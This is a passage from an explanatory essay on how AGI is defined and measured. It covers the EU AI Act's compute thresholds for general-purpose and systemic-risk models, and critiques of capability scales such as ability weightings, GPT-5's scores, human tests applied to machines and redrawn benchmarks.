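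"Significant" and "competently" are vague, so in July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with a rule of thumb. A model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A chess program would not count, however much computation went into it. The Commission also excluded models that can only transcribe speech, even those above the threshold, because their range of tasks is too narrow.

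The old split survives in the law, where it now helps determine a supplier's duties. Rehak can call a chatbot domain-specific and Agüera y Arcas can call it AGI, but its supplier has the same duties either way. A spectacular success would not usually change a model's status, because the model would already have been in the category when it was released. This is not evasive, because the category was never meant to measure progress towards human intelligence.

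The Act does use ability to define a stricter class, for models with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that they do once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, but a company may argue that its model is an exception. The standard rises as the best models improve, but this is written into the law.

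### Weights, human tests and redrawn scales

Critics of these measures object that somebody has to choose the weights and the cut-offs. Even with equal weights, the result depends on how one divides the abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares an earlier list of 16 abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew with the ten in *A Definition of AGI*, which he wrote with 32 others. The list for machines omits six of the 16, including smell and touch. It counts long-term memory as two abilities instead of one, and speed as one instead of two.

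If we rescore GPT-5 on McGrew's remaining ten, its memory earns 2 points out of 10 instead of 4 out of 20. If it is equally good at both kinds of speed, it earns 6 out of 20 for them instead of 3 out of 10, and its total changes only from 57 to 58. But the forgetful model in the earlier example would rise from 90 to 95, because its missing ability would now be half of one entry. Later versions of the psychological theory also separate learning from retrieval, so the newer list is not arbitrary, though it is still a choice.

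The best reply is to publish the whole profile so that readers can apply other weights. Some conclusions do not depend on the weights. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so its total is at least as high under any weighting. It is unknown whether a score of 57 means "more than halfway", because nobody has shown that the remaining points are as easy to gain as the first ones.

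Tests designed for people may also measure something different in a machine. A psychologist can learn a lot from a short test because people who do well on it tend to do well on related tasks, but this pattern may not hold for machines. Morris and colleagues warned that researchers would have to check whether such tests suit computers before using them. The speed tests in *A Definition of AGI* include reaction time and skill at moving a mouse pointer, and GPT-5 earned only three points out of ten for speed, although it writes faster than any person. The paper reduces the problem by testing many small abilities separately instead of inferring them from a few. Some failures also matter whatever their cause. For example, if a model cannot recall what a customer told it the day before, the customer has to repeat it.

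Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general. They call Morris and colleagues' version of AGI unfeasible, partly because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. But the theorem covers all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn. Morris and colleagues ask only for good performance on most of the non-physical tasks that people do, and humans already show that one learning system can learn a great many of those.

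People can also redraw a scale as easily as a label. Morris and colleagues wanted testers to keep adding new tasks, METR has added longer ones, and the ARC Prize Foundation has replaced its puzzles twice. Someone determined to deny that AGI has arrived could keep adding tasks forever. But changes to a test are on record, so testers can run an old model on the new version, or a new model on the old one, and see how much of a fall in scores comes from the change. They have no such check when a speaker starts using "narrow" in a different sense without saying so.

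Aguilera Briones would also ask who wrote a scale, who certifies the results and who may revise it. Google DeepMind employs the researchers who wrote *Levels of AGI* and several of those who wrote *Humanity's First Exam*. It also makes some of the models they rate, so someone outside the company should repeat the ratings.

People can also switch between scales without changing any of them. Aguilera Briones writes that the Levels, the ten abilities and Chollet's measure of learning are "three quantities", not three estimates of one quantity. In November 2026 an enthusiast could quote the 27-hour horizon, a sceptic could quote the evaluations that METR's staff found useless, and both would be reporting the same research correctly. Each would have a stronger case if they had named their measure before METR published.
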